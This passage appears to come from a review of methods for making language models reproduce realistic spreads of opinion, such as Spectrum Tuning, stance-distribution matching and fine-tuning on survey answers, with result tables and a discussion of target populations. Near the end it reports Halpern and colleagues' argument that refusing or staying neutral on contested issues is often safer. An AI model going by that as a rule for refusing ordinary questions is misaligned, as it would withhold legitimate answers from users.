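In both runs, the stances moved closer to the target, but the rewarded value still became one-sided. Each finished model was compared with the starting model, not with one trained on the same reward without the new penalty, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing the penalty prevented.

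The second run also shows how much the choice of target matters. Its target gave no weight to the neutral midpoint, and most of the improvement came from cutting neutral answers from 24% to 14%. A developer who values Overton pluralism might consider that a loss, because a balanced answer can cover both sides.

In both runs, the target applied to all the relevant questions together, because estimating the mix for each question would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues think a target across questions suits real use better. But a user who repeats a question could still get the same side every time, so the method doesn't necessarily restore distributional pluralism on any single question.

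### Changing the data

#### Spectrum Tuning

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use the ordinary cross-entropy loss but change the training examples. Typical SFT gives the model one good answer to each request. A Spectrum Tuning example contains a description of a task followed by many answers from the same source, such as a series of random draws or one person's replies to a survey. The answers appear in random order, and the loss applies only to the answers.

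The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching each answer's probability to how common that answer is. With each further answer, it can adjust to the particular person or source. In a fifth of the examples, the researchers leave out the description and don't count the first answer, so the model has to learn from the answers alone. The model sees each training sequence only once, which limits the overconfidence that repeated training can cause.

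The data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, and the test tasks come from sources outside the training set. The table shows average results for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Divergence, measured on seven datasets that include opinions, personality questions and random draws, is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance used for the survey comparisons. The last two columns show the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks such as listing items that meet a requirement.

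| Version | Divergence from target | Valid answers, description only | Valid answers, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Base + Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Instruction-tuned + Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to recovery. Instruction tuning had almost tripled the divergence, and Spectrum Tuning reduced it to the level found in models that had never been instruction-tuned, so further training can undo the loss on these tasks.

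The results for opinions alone are similar, though the advantage over base models is smaller. On 1,000 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 after instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning of the base model. For Qwen, the figures were 0.088, 0.274 and 0.090. Across all seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one.

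Base models look better on this measure than they would in use, because it is calculated only from the probability they give to valid answers. Base models gave valid answers about half of their total probability, and Spectrum Tuning raised that share above 90%.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested steerability by giving models some of a person's answers and asking them to predict the next one. Instruction tuning reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On the World Values Survey, the Gemma base model was right 42.1% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 40.4% and the spectrum-tuned version 42.6%. The models differed much more in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for the base model, 22 for the instruction-tuned version and less than 1 for the spectrum-tuned one.

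A spectrum-tuned model is not a good general assistant, however. On standard tests of ability, it performs about as well as its base model and generally worse than the instruction-tuned version. Human judges also rated replies to open-ended chat prompts. On one set of 100 prompts, the spectrum-tuned Gemma gave a larger number of distinct valid replies than either of the other versions. On a second set, where many prompts had specific requirements such as a five-word answer, it did no better than the base model. Sorensen and colleagues think developers may need separate models for general assistance and for varied replies, or a way to combine the two when a user asks a question.

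#### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer who wants a model to match one population can fine-tune it on that population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using answers from the World Values Survey and two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies.

They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If people split 40/30/20/10 across four answers, it is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. For a model that splits 97/1/1/1, it is 0.94, about three times as high. For a model that picks at random, it is 0.25, slightly below the human figure. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical collision probabilities between 1.6 and 2.9 times the human figure. After fine-tuning on enough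 survey answers, all four came close to the human figure on all three surveys.

The same method can correct a model whose answers vary too much. Before fine-tuning, the models' solutions to programming problems had similarity scores ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 times those of human solutions. Fine-tuning brought both the low and the high scores closer to the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that if p is the population's distribution of answers and q is the model's, the gap between their collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(p‖q). If the KL divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that learns the population's answers well must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without matching the population's answers, because collision probability, like entropy, doesn't depend on which answer gets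 which share.

#### Why survey training narrowed the answers in another study

This result seems to contradict Ziaei's finding that survey training reduced the spread of answers, but the studies used different losses. Skobelev and colleagues used cross-entropy to train their models to imitate people's answers, while Ziaei used DPO on pairs of answers.

In the 40/30/20/10 example, cross-entropy would train an ideal model to answer in exactly those proportions. DPO with β at 0.1 would train it to give the most common answer about 95% of the time, if raters preferred the answers in the same proportions and the reference model gave all four equal probability. The 95% figure only illustrates the mechanism, because Ziaei's pairs were not built this way.

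The tests also differed. Ziaei used greedy decoding, which lowered the measured spread, but this can't be the main explanation, because sampling from the survey-trained model barely changed the result. Ziaei also tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. The guarantee about collision probabilities applies only where the model is close to the population's real distribution, and good results on familiar questions don't ensure that it will be close on new ones.

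Rewarding each answer according to its popularity, as Ziaei did with GRPO, doesn't prevent the narrowing either. To preserve the proportion of people who hold each view, a training method has to score the whole distribution of answers, as cross-entropy and stance-distribution matching do.

### Training for coverage within one answer

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, from February 2026, trains models to cover more viewpoints in their answers. A model could earn the highest reward for coverage by repeating the same complete summary every time, so this kind of training does not necessarily make its answers more varied.

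A reward for coverage alone does not discourage the model from including positions that nobody holds, so it must be combined with a penalty for invalid views. The reward also depends on a list of reasonable views, so the model receives no reward for including a view that is missing from the list.

### What each method restores

The table compares the methods that have detailed test results. The reward functions differ from the other methods because the researchers did not train assistants with them.

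| Method | What improved | Tested on opinions? | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Spread of answers | Yes, but not compared with people | 7B |
| Conditional preference matching | Match with the reward model | No | 1.3B and 7B |
| Several reward functions | Match with raters' splits | Only by ranking answers, some to value-related prompts | 8B |
| Stance-distribution matching | Mix of stances across questions | Yes, on cultural values | 8B |
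| Spectrum Tuning | Spread and steerability | Yes, compared with people | 8B to 14B |
| SFT on survey answers | Spread of answers | Yes, compared with people | 2B to 4B |

The two methods that train on people's answers with ordinary cross-entropy provide the strongest evidence that training can restore a realistic spread of opinions. Neither has produced a model that both matches a population's opinions and works as well as a normal assistant. The methods that modify preference tuning are closer to how developers train assistants, but have less evidence that they reproduce real differences of opinion. Stance-distribution matching may not preserve steerability, a question Dierking and colleagues leave for future work.

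### Who chooses the population

Someone has to decide whose distribution a distribution-matching method should match. In Soft Preference Learning and preference matching, this choice is easy to overlook because the target comes from the preference data. At α = 1, a model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset would mostly represent the 28 people who made most of the dataset's comparisons. Slocum and colleagues trained their mathematics models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgments, so proportional representation would mean reproducing GPT-4's preferences. One of the four datasets behind the calibrated reward functions also uses scores from models instead of people.

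Stance-distribution matching makes the choice of target distribution explicit, but in its two runs the researchers set the targets themselves rather than taking them from a survey. Survey training takes its target from the people who answered the survey. Spectrum Tuning lets the user make more of this choice by describing a population in the prompt, although the model can only match groups it has learned enough about.

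Developers also have to decide which questions should have a mix of answers. Xiao and colleagues want models to match preferences only where there is no single correct answer. Halpern and colleagues go further, saying that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views. Following this advice would exclude many of the questions people disagree on most.

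### Use by leading developers

None of the papers on these methods reports that a leading developer has adopted one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of several high-profile systems trained them on a single winner for each pair of answers and discarded the data on how raters split. Halpern and colleagues' own method needs that data. Meta aims for Llama 4 to explain both sides of an issue, but that aim does not cover what share of people hold each view. But some companies may use a similar method without saying so.
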